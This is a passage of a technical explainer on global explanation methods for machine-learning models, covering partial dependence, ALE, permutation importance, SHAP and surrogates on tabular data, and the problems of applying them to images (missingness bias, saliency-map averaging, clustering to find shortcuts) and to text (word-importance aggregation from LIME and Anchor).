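# Global explanations for image and text models, and why the methods for tabular data do not carry over easily

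## What a global explanation is and how it is made for tabular data

Machine-learning models such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict well, but nobody can tell from their parameters what drives the predictions. Researchers in explainable AI try to find out. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset or class of inputs, for example "across all applicants, the approval score rises with income." A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for a single input, for example "this applicant scored 0.5, mostly because of a low income." A regulator who wants to know how a bank's model treats applicants in general needs a global explanation, while an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected them needs a local one.

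Researchers developed most of the standard global methods for tabular data, which has rows and columns, with each column recording the same quantity for every row. For example, a bank's file may have one row per applicant and columns for income and age. Images and text are unstructured data, because their raw inputs have no fixed meaning. The top-left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a roof in the next. An input feature is one raw input to the model, whether a column, a pixel or a word.

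An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction, such as −0.10 for income in one applicant's result. A saliency map is the set of attributions for one image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels, which might show a bright patch over a dog's ears. Activations are the numbers a network layer computes for a given input, such as the 512 values one layer produces for one photograph.

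### Five methods on one small example

Take an invented lender whose model computes

approval score = 0.2 + 0.01 × income in thousands + 0.1 if age is over 40.

Four people apply. The last two columns hold attributions, whose calculation comes further down.

| Age | Income (thousands) | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 35 | 50 | 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
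| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 55 | 50 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

If the formula were hidden, an analyst could only feed rows to the model and read the scores. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) distinguish two things the analyst might want to know about a column: its effect (which way and how far the prediction moves when the column changes) and its importance (how much the column matters to the model's accuracy or to the spread of its predictions).

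Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, estimates an effect. Choose a value $v$ for one column, write it into every row, leave the other columns alone, and average the predictions. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives the estimate for two columns; for any number of them it is

$$\widehat{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

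where $f$ is the model, $n$ the number of rows, and $x_{i,\setminus j}$ everything in row $i$ except column $j$. With all four incomes at 30, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.55. With all four at 50, the average is 0.75. The curve climbs by 0.2 over 20 thousand of income, so the analyst has recovered the hidden 0.01.

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, is Apley's alternative. It also produces a curve for each column, but it never moves a row far from where it started:

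$$ALE_j(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,X_j = z\right]dz - \text{constant}$$

In practice, the analyst divides the column's range into intervals. For each row, the analyst subtracts the prediction at the lower edge of the row's interval from the prediction at the upper edge, then averages these differences within each interval. Adding up the averages from the lowest interval to $v$ gives the curve, and the constant only centres it on zero. As *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains, taking differences removes the main effects of the other columns, and summing them restores the column's own main effect. If the range from 30 to 50 is one interval here, all four differences are 0.2, the same rise as in the partial dependence curve. Apart from the centring, the two curves can differ only when the column varies with other columns and its effect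 in the model also depends on their values.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001 for random forests, instead measures how much the model's error grows after shuffling one column among the rows, so that it no longer carries information about the outcome. Suppose the true outcomes for the four applicants equal their scores, so that the error starts at zero. Averaged over all 24 possible shuffles, shuffling income raises the mean absolute error to 0.10, and shuffling age raises it to 0.05.

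Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players, and SHAP is the best-known way of applying them to models. SHAP starts from the average prediction, 0.65 in this example, and reveals one applicant's columns one at a time. At each step, it fills in the columns still hidden with values from the other rows and records how the expected score changes. A column's attribution is its average change over all the orders in which the columns could appear. For the 25-year-old, revealing the income moves the expected score from 0.65 to 0.55, and then revealing the age moves it to 0.50. The order makes no difference here because this model adds its terms.

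These are local explanations. To get a global one, analysts average the absolute values of the attributions over the dataset, because positive and negative attributions would otherwise cancel. In the table, these averages are 0.10 for income and 0.05 for age. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that one applicant's attributions add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the average score, but the averaged absolute values have no comparable property.

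The most direct approach is a surrogate model. The analyst fits a readable model, such as a linear regression or a shallow decision tree, to the original model's predictions and interprets that instead. An ordinary regression on the four scores gives 0.15 + 0.0075 × income + 0.005 × age. It reproduces every score in the table exactly, but it understates the income effect by a quarter and replaces the model's jump at age 40 with a steady slope. For a 70-year-old with an income of 30 thousand, the surrogate gives 0.725 where the model gives 0.60. Four rows are very few, but a surrogate fitted to more data can also match those data and misdescribe the model, so analysts usually test it on rows they did not use to fit it.

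In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned explanations into predictors by reading off each column's effect and adding the effects up, fitting only an overall level. They proved that when columns are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the additive summary that approximates the model with the least squared error. This sum does not capture interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another.

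They then tested this on four kinds of model and 13 real datasets, which had between 5 and 57 columns. On unseen rows, the rebuilt predictions explained about 70% of the variance in the model's own output with partial dependence, 71% with ALE and 80% with SHAP. On the original task, SHAP's rebuilt predictor reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.895 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), against 0.917 for the models themselves, which is a good result for a handful of curves.

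### What the methods need from the data

All five methods depend on conditions that a table like the lender's meets so easily that they are hard to notice.

Global explanation methods for tabular data need a column to mean the same thing in every row. Setting income to 50 for all four applicants makes sense because 50 represents the same income for each of them. Shuffling a column and averaging its attributions also depend on this consistent meaning.

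The output is a curve or a score for each column, and a person must read them all, so the table must have few columns. Molnar and colleagues mention a study that predicted personality from smartphone use with 1,821 columns, many of them dependent on one another. Later researchers made the problem manageable by scoring groups of columns, such as app usage and music consumption. Computing time matters too. In Zhu and Apley's examples, which had 10,000 to 17,333 rows, computing one column's Shapley importance took 12 to 40 minutes on a laptop, while computing their ALE-based scores took about three seconds or less.

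We must also be able to change one column and still have a plausible row. A bank could have a 25-year-old customer who earns 50 thousand, so the model's score for that person is worth including in the average. If a row could never occur, its score reflects how the model happens to behave far from its training data.

Finally, the output has to be a single number, because every calculation above subtracts or averages predictions. A classifier with several classes can meet this requirement if we take the score of one class at a time, as *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) does. A model that writes a paragraph has no such obvious number.

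Pixels and words make these conditions hard to meet. Real tables violate them too, so it would be unfair to compare pixels and words with an ideal table.

### Correlated columns

In a typical case, *TWICE* (2026) predicts wages from data in which age and years with the current employer rise together. Partial dependence gives every row a long tenure, including those of the youngest workers, so the model predicts wages for people who can't exist. Permutation importance creates such rows when it shuffles a column, and the usual form of SHAP creates them when it fills in hidden columns.

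Zhu and Apley measured how this can affect importance scores. They simulated two columns that were nearly copies of each other and mattered about equally, drew 100 samples of 200 rows, and trained a neural network on each. A correct score would be roughly 0.3 for both columns. Averaged over the 100 runs, the Shapley scores (here the root of the mean squared value) came close to that. In the worst run they were 0.689 and 0.005, so one of the two columns appeared to have almost no importance. The worst run for the ALE-based score gave 0.202 and 0.379. Differences between the networks caused some of this spread, but the ALE-based scores came from the same networks and varied much less. Someone with one dataset and one model sees only a single run and can't tell from it whether the scores are far off.

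Even mild correlation between columns may make importance rankings unreliable. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 columns and compared the rankings from four popular methods with the coefficients that had generated the data. With independent columns, the agreement was close to perfect. With a median correlation of about 0.20 between columns, the median rank agreement fell to between roughly 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some of the 500 repetitions. These results probably overstate the explanations' errors, because a trained model can rely on two correlated columns in different proportions from the process that generated the data. An explanation that reported the model's proportions correctly would then score lower in this comparison.

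It is unclear which models are hardest to explain when features are correlated. In simulations with a correlation of 0.85, Selbæk and Hammer found that summed partial dependence curves still reproduced about 89 to 91% of the variance in the predictions of tree ensembles, but only 54% for a neural network. They suspect, but did not test, that trees stay within the range of values they learned while smooth models extrapolate to meaningless values. Zhu and Apley found the opposite in one example, where Shapley scores ranked the features correctly for the neural network but not for the tree models.

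An obvious repair is to fill in only values that fit the rest of the row, but this changes what the importance score measures. If two columns have a correlation of 0.9, each is largely predictable from the other, so a shuffle that respects the correlation barely changes the prediction. In the linear model that Zhu and Apley analyse, each column then keeps only 19% of the importance it would have if the two were independent. More strangely, the corresponding version of Shapley values gives a column that the model ignores about half as much credit as the correlated column that the model uses. Molnar and colleagues describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. The Shapley result seems to disqualify this version for auditing the model itself, though someone studying the data may want exactly this kind of score.

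ALE avoids most of the dilemma because it shifts each row only within a narrow interval. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends it when inputs are strongly correlated. But on Selbæk and Hammer's 13 datasets, where columns depend on one another, ALE and partial dependence differed by only 0.011 in the share of variance reproduced, too little to tell them apart. SHAP reproduced more than either. Selbæk and Hammer tentatively suggest that ALE gains from handling correlation but loses about as much from interactions.

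### Averages that hide subgroups

Interactions between columns can make a global explanation misleading even when the columns are independent and every row is realistic. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome in which a column $X_2$ has a slope of −6 for half the rows and +6 for the other half, depending on the sign of a column $X_3$. They trained a random forest on the data and drew the partial dependence curve for $X_2$, which was almost flat. Someone using the curve as a global explanation would conclude that $X_2$ hardly matters, although it matters for every row in the dataset.

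Partial dependence also depends on the dataset used for averaging. Baniecki and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when two columns have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the second column is positive in half the rows, partial dependence for the first is flat at 0.5. If it is positive in 90% of them, the curve for the same model jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 where the first column changes from negative to positive.

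The same thing happens with real data. Zhu and Apley trained a network on 17,333 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with ten columns. When columns were scored by their average effect alone, the working-day column scored 0.09 and the hour column scored 1.23. When interactions were included, the working-day column scored 0.56 and became the second most important. Rentals peak at the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days.

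Analysts can catch this by drawing a separate curve for each row, known as an individual conditional expectation curve, and checking whether the curves fan out or cross. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) also points to regional methods, which split the data into parts where the curves roughly agree and report an effect for each part. In the bike data, that means one curve for working days and one for all other days. This split is easy to make and describe because "working day" was already a column.

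## What happens when the tabular methods are applied to pixels

Many image classifiers take photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 input features. An analyst could put such photographs into a table, with one row per photograph and one column per value, and run any of the tabular methods on it, but the results would be nearly useless.

### A pixel as a column

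In a model that scores photographs for "horse", one column holds the red value of the top-left pixel. To compute one point on this column's partial dependence curve, the analyst sets the value to 200 in every photograph and averages the scores. This average has no clear interpretation, because a red value of 200 may come from a sunset in one photograph and a barn door in the next, whereas an income of 50 thousand meant the same for all four of the lender's applicants. The same object can also appear in different columns. If a horse stands ten pixels further to the left, thousands of columns change even though the horse is the same. This is the correspondence problem: pixels at the same position in two photographs usually show unrelated things.

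The curve would also be almost flat. One pixel is a fifty-thousandth of the image, and its neighbours usually have nearly the same colour, so changing it removes hardly any information. Correlated columns caused similar trouble in tables, but a pixel has dozens of near-copies where a column had one or two. Permutation importance would be close to zero for each pixel, although the pixels together determine the prediction.

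A set of 150,528 curves is too many for a person to read, and computation would also take too long. Zhu and Apley needed at least 12 minutes to compute the Shapley importance of one column. At that rate, computing it for all 150,528 inputs of a single image model would take almost three and a half years.

An analyst can reduce the number of features by grouping pixels into blocks, much as researchers grouped the 1,821 columns of smartphone data. Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels divide the image into 196 patches, and changing a whole patch can noticeably change the score. But the correspondence problem remains, and changing whole patches also produces images unlike any in the training data. If the analyst shuffles the central patch among photographs, a square of kitchen tiles may land on a horse's flank. ALE would avoid such images by changing the values only slightly, but a slight change to one pixel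 barely affects the score.

Image classifiers give a score for each class, so they easily meet the condition that the output be a single number. They don't easily meet any of the other conditions that tables meet.

Local explanations suffer much less from these problems. Within one photograph, a patch shows one particular thing, so it makes sense to ask how much that patch contributed to the prediction. Researchers have therefore often computed attributions for single images first and then tried to combine them, though both steps have their own problems.

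### Blanking parts of an image

Many attribution methods remove part of the input and record how the score changes. Every pixel in an image must have a value, so analysts usually paint the removed part black or grey. Researchers call the absence of an input feature "missingness" and the distortion from imitating it badly "missingness bias".

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this distortion on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They removed 16 × 16 pixel patches step by step from the input of two networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete grid of pixels, so they painted the removed patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a unit called a token and processes the tokens as a set, so they could leave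 out the tokens for the removed patches.

As Jain and colleagues blacked out more patches, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions therefore reflected the black squares, which do look a bit like a crossword, instead of the remaining picture. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. ViT-S mostly kept its predictions or moved to a similar class, for example from flatworm to sea slug.

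LIME is a local method that removes random sets of patches from one image, in this case 1,000 times, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the remaining patches. The coefficients serve as attributions. To test how the fill colour affects the attributions, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. If the attributions described the model, the colour should hardly matter. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little better than random rankings would.

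The rankings for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because leaving out a token involves no colour. A better test is to remove the top-ranked patches and see how quickly the prediction changes. For ResNet-50, removing random patches changed the predictions about as fast as removing LIME's top-ranked patches. For ViT-S, following the model's own LIME ranking changed them clearly faster than removing patches at random.

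Filling the patches instead with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or random colours for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the objects in fully blurred images, so blurring does not really remove them.

Missingness bias is a particular problem for global explanations. Random errors in the attributions shrink when averaged over thousands of images, but an error that pushes every image towards "crossword" does not. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found such an error in a medical model. Their classifier correctly recognised a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out patches away from the tumour and left it visible. Across the dataset, blacking out patches pushed predictions towards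 "healthy", even when they spared the central patches where tumours were most likely to be. The classifier was a vision transformer, so using a transformer does not rule out the bias, although Jain and colleagues found that black patches affected the transformer ViT-S much less than ResNet-50. Leaving out the tokens for the missing patches worked better still.

To measure the skew, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class before and after blanking:

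$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after blanking. If a hypothetical model labels half of the complete scans healthy and 90% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. The measure therefore misses errors that cancel out, such as when blanking switches ten scans from tumour to healthy and ten others from healthy to tumour.

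Several remedies exist, and each has a drawback. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, and the retrained network's LIME ranking then clearly beat a random one. But the retrained network is a different model, so its explanations need not apply to the original. This remedy therefore suits someone willing to deploy the retrained network, but it doesn't help someone auditing a model already in service.

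*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a way to remove parts of an image without changing the network's weights. The method tracks the removed region at every layer. Before each filter passes over the edge of the region, the method fills a narrow border with the average of the neighbouring values, so that the filter does not react to an artificial edge. The network in effect processes an irregularly shaped image. With up to half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

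They also point out that the shape of a blank region can reveal what was there. If someone cuts a dog out of a photograph along its outline, the hole has the shape of a dog, and a model can use that. Filling the hole with realistic content from a generative model may be even worse, because the generative model will probably paint a snout back onto a dog whose snout was removed.

Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy requires much less computation. They apply a linear correction to the model's class scores, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a blanked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the skew as much as retraining or redesigning the network did, and sometimes more. It also improved the LIME and SHAP rankings on the brain scans. However, the correction is fitted to the original prediction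 even when the blanking covers the tumour, so it could partly restore a diagnosis that the visible pixels no longer support.

Attributions computed by blanking parts of an image depend on the blanking method as well as the model. An analyst who can't use one of these remedies should at least repeat the calculation with a different fill and check whether the ranking stays the same.

### Averaging saliency maps

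Some methods avoid blanking by tracing the class score back through the network to the pixels. If such a method gave a perfectly accurate saliency map for every image, the obvious next step would be to average the maps, as analysts average SHAP attributions for a table.

Consider an invented horse classifier. In 20% of the horse photographs, a watermark in one of the four corners decides the class, and the watermark has a saliency of 1. Each corner contains it equally often, so any one corner has a saliency of 1 in 5% of the photographs and 0 in the rest. The horse's body is always in the centre, with a saliency of 0.3 in every photograph. The averages are

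- horse's body: 1.00 × 0.3 = 0.30
- each corner: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

On the averaged map, the centre is six times as bright as any corner. A reader would conclude that the model recognises horses by their bodies, although the watermark determines the class in one in five photographs.

Part of this loss would also occur in tabular data. A column called "watermark present" would have an average attribution of 0.20, because averages always understate rare causes. The further drop from 0.20 to 0.05 happens because the watermark's position varies between images. With more possible positions, it would become indistinguishable from the background. The same would happen to the horse's body if it weren't always in the centre.

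A watermark of this kind is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, make the same objection to averaged maps and add one that applies even to a single map. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered, but not whether their colour, their texture or the shape they form was responsible. To illustrate this, they gave every class of handwritten digit its own background colour and trained a network that reached nearly 100% accuracy after a few passes through the data. They argue that a saliency map would probably highlight the background but would not show that its colour was what mattered. In a table, the column's name supplies this information, so a reader who sees an attribution of −0.10 to income knows what the number refers to.

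### Images that line up

Averaging works much better when the same pixel shows the same thing in every image, a little like a column in a table. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, call such images aligned. Chest X-rays are roughly aligned without processing, and brain scans are aligned once software has fitted them to a common template.

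Engelmann and colleagues used retinal photographs with a very wide field of view from a public set of 13,047 images collected at a Japanese hospital. After removing images that showed other diseases, they had 4,894 healthy images, 3,261 with diabetic retinopathy, 2,440 with glaucoma and 933 with retinal detachment. They flipped all the right eyes horizontally so that landmarks such as the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, fell in nearly the same place. They used 70% of the images for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept all images of one patient in the same part.

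They then trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, to detect the three diseases. On the test images, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.98 for retinal detachment, 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.92 for glaucoma. To get a saliency map for each image and disease, they used Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their influence on the class score. For each disease $l$, they averaged the maps of the $n_l$ images that really showed it:

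$$E^{l} = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \hat{p}_i(l)\,E_i^{l}$$

$E_i^l$ is the map for image $i$, and $\hat{p}_i(l)$ is the probability that the model gives to the disease in that image. If a pixel has a saliency of 0.8 in an image with a probability of 0.9, and 0.2 in an image with a probability of 0.4, its average is (0.72 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.40. The weighting reduces the influence of images in which the model hardly detected the disease, because their maps were very noisy. The overall map is the unweighted average of the three disease maps.

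The disease maps mostly agreed with medical knowledge. The glaucoma map was brightest around the optic disc, where the disease damages the nerve. The map for diabetic retinopathy was also brightest there but spread further across the retina, as the disease does. The map for retinal detachment was brightest in the upper right, where detachments are more common. Some bright patches made less sense. The glaucoma map had them at the left and right edges of the retina, and the detachment map had one in the bottom-right corner of the image, outside the retina.

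A plausible map can still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. To test it, Engelmann and colleagues ranked the regions of the image by the overall map and replaced them with random noise in steps of 5%, starting with the least important. At each step they measured the AUC without retraining the model. In a second test, they started with only noise and restored the least important regions first.

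Erasing half of the image reduced performance very little. For glaucoma, the most important 5% of the image was enough for an AUC above 0.8. Restoring regions raised the AUC almost steadily, and for glaucoma it jumped when the last 5%, which contains the optic disc, was restored. But the model already detected glaucoma well from the outer regions alone. Testing in both directions revealed this duplicated information, which erasing alone would have missed.

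With only the least important 5% of the image restored, the AUC was already between 0.6 and 0.7, although these regions lie outside the retina and should contain no information about disease. The same regions were erased in every image, so the shape of the erased area can't explain this result. Something in the restored pixels must differ between patients with and without the diseases. Engelmann and colleagues suspect an artefact in the data and recommend looking for it before anyone uses such a model in practice. On the complete images, the model does not seem to rely on the artefact, since erasing these regions barely lowered the AUC.

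Two features of the study make its results look somewhat better than they might elsewhere. Engelmann and colleagues trained the model on some images that had 5 to 40% of their area covered with noise, which should limit missingness bias at least until the erased area grows much larger than that. They also did not compare their ranking with a simpler one, such as working inwards from the rim, which might have done fairly well too because the optic disc is near the middle.

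Even with aligned images, averaging saliency maps loses information. Engelmann and colleagues note that a region can look the same on the averaged map whether the model uses all of it in every image or a different spot each time. They suggest also computing how much each pixel's saliency varies between images. This would not be enough for ordinary photographs, which rarely line up.

### Clustering the maps

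Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, group saliency maps much as regional methods group the rows of a table. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), starts by computing a saliency map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique distributes the class score backwards from layer to layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution, until it reaches the pixels.

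They then shrink every map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells and link each map to the few others most similar to it. This gives a network of maps. To find groups in it, they write the links into a matrix $W$, with $W_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and compute the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. With four maps, of which the first two are linked to each other and the last two are linked to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. In real data a few links usually run between groups, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$, which works the same way.) A standard clustering algorithm then assigns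 the maps to groups, and a person looks at examples from each.

They applied this to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image regions with hand-designed measurements and feeds the summary to a linear model. On horses, their average precision was almost equal, at 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

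The Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horse photographs fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a copyright watermark, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this watermark, at the bottom or in the bottom-left corner. Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one dense group, so the saliency maps were needed to find the four groups.

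Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing the images. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier predicted "horse". Removing the watermark made practically no difference to the neural network. These edits provide much stronger evidence than the clusters alone, which are only a hint about where to look.

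Researchers had already found the watermark by inspecting individual maps, so SpRAy's discovery of it is less impressive than it may seem. The watermark also shows up in the plain average. The averaged horse map for the Fisher vector classifier is bright in the bottom-left corner because this watermark, unlike the invented one, stays in about the same place. The neural network's behaviour on aeroplanes is a better example of what clustering adds. The network needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The team missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after clustering. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

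Later work suggests that the method is useful beyond one benchmark. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to ImageNet and scores how cleanly the maps of a class separate into groups, which helps an analyst decide which of the 1,000 classes to inspect. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a similar problem with the horse watermark in another kind of model, an anomaly detector. The detector learned to pick out horse photographs as anomalies among ImageNet images, and its heat maps highlighted the watermark.

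Clustering does not solve the correspondence problem, however, because SpRAy compares the maps cell by cell. Hinns and Martens placed images of handwritten digits at four positions and applied SpRAy. The clusters followed the digit's position rather than its shape. Their evidence is a single scatter plot with no measure of the effect's strength, but the result is what one would expect from a cell-by-cell comparison. The two watermark groups in the horse data may well have the same cause, since resizing upright and wide photographs to the same grid changes where the watermark falls.

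This weakness would be tolerable for the invented classifier. SpRAy would probably return four small groups, each with one bright corner, and a person looking at the photographs would soon notice the same watermark in all of them. If the watermark could appear anywhere, there might be no group to find. Hinns and Martens therefore label the regions of each image before counting, so that they can count watermarks regardless of position.

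## What happens when the tabular methods are applied to words

Text needs no such labelling, because a computer can recognise a word wherever it appears. An analyst can put customer reviews into a table with one row per review and one column per word, and enter how often each word occurs. Researchers call this a bag of words because it keeps the words of a text but not their order. The column "refund" has a name and counts the same word in every row, so a ranked list of words can serve as a global explanation, unlike a ranked list of pixels.

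A word's meaning is only partly fixed, so text falls somewhere between tables and images. How well a word list describes a model depends mostly on whether the model takes context into account.

### How words differ from columns

One customer writes "they sent my refund the next day" and another writes "I am still waiting for my refund". A model that takes whole sentences as input might treat "refund" as praise in the first and as a complaint in the second, and the word's average effect would describe neither sentence. Two curves were enough to describe the similar interaction in the bike-rental data, but a word can appear in far more than two contexts.

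The table also ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have identical rows although they mean opposite things. Conversely, the list splits a single idea among its synonyms. If a model responds to the idea that the customer wants money back, "refund", "reimbursement" and "repay" may each rank too low for anyone to notice.

The tabular methods also have to change one column at a time. For partial dependence, the analyst would need to insert "refund" into every review and, if the model reads words in order, choose where to put it. Removing a word is easier, but removing "never" from "I never got a refund" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and removing "got" leaves a fragment unlike most training text. Analysts can put a placeholder in the gap or let a language model fill it, but the choice can affect the scores, as the fill colour did for images.

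### When a word list is enough

A word list is adequate for a linear bag-of-words classifier, which computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the text, $w_j$ is the word's weight and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a complaint detector computes −1 + 2 × refund + 1.5 × broken − 1.5 × great. Every "great" lowers the score by 1.5, including the one in "not great". This is a poor way to read English, but the list of weights describes exactly what the model does. Context can't change a word's effect in this model, so the list leaves nothing out.

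The list still has to be short. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can make sense of a prediction when hundreds or thousands of words contribute to it, even if they can see every weight. A reader also needs to know how often each word occurs, because a large weight on a rare word has little effect across the dataset.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in "Why Should I Trust You?" and tested it on simple models. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, and they knew which words the model had used for each review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

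Even an incomplete list of words can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a non-linear bag-of-words classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME attributed one of its predictions partly to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Training without many of the misleading words lowered accuracy on the newsgroup posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

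### Turning local scores into a ranking

Neural networks that process words in context have no fixed weight per word that analysts can read off. Instead, analysts usually score the words in each document with a local method and combine the scores. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, call global scores made by averaging the absolute values of local scores "makeshift", because the local methods were not designed to give a global view.

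For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Let $W_{ij}$ be the coefficient that it gives to word $j$ in document $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues define the word's global importance as

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

These scores were intended for choosing a few documents to show to a person, not for printing as a list. The method repeatedly adds the document whose words contribute the most importance not yet covered. The square root affects this choice because it limits how much one very common word can add to the total, but it does not change the order of words in a ranked list.

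van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, object that the sum rewards a word for being common. "The" can collect a high total from thousands of tiny scores. Their main alternative divides the total by $n_j$, the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero score:

$$I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i |W_{ij}|$$

This rule assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, but the effect can change with context. Van der Linden and colleagues note that a word gets a low average if it is decisive for one class but irrelevant in documents of other classes. For tasks with many classes, they therefore propose another rule, which lowers the square-root score of words whose importance is spread over several classes.

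*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) applies these rules to another local method, Anchor. To test one occurrence of a word, Anchor keeps that word in place, masks others at random and uses a small language model to fill the gaps. If the classifier's prediction stays the same in a large enough share of the altered texts, Anchor flags the occurrence as an anchor, so each occurrence gets a yes or a no instead of a graded score.

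Let $A_j^+$ be the number of flagged occurrences of word $j$ in documents that the model assigns to one class, and $A_j^-$ the number of unflagged ones. The square-root rule becomes $\sqrt{A_j^+}$, and the average rule becomes $A_j^+ / (A_j^+ + A_j^-)$. Here is an invented case with only three words, scored for the class "complaint":

| Word | Occurrences | Flagged | Square-root rule | Average rule | Probabilistic correction |
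|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 200 | 14.1 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| refund | 100 | 90 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| rare word | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

"Refund" is clearly the most informative entry, but neither older rule ranks it first. The square-root rule puts "the" at the top because 2% of a very large number is still a lot. The average rule ranks another word higher based on a single occurrence, which could easily be an accident.

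The last column is Mor and colleagues' own proposal. They assume that a flag is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and is otherwise noise, which falls on words in proportion to how often they occur unflagged. Estimating the genuine part gives

$$q_j = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A_j^+}{\sum_k A_k^+} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A_j^-}{\sum_k A_k^-}$$

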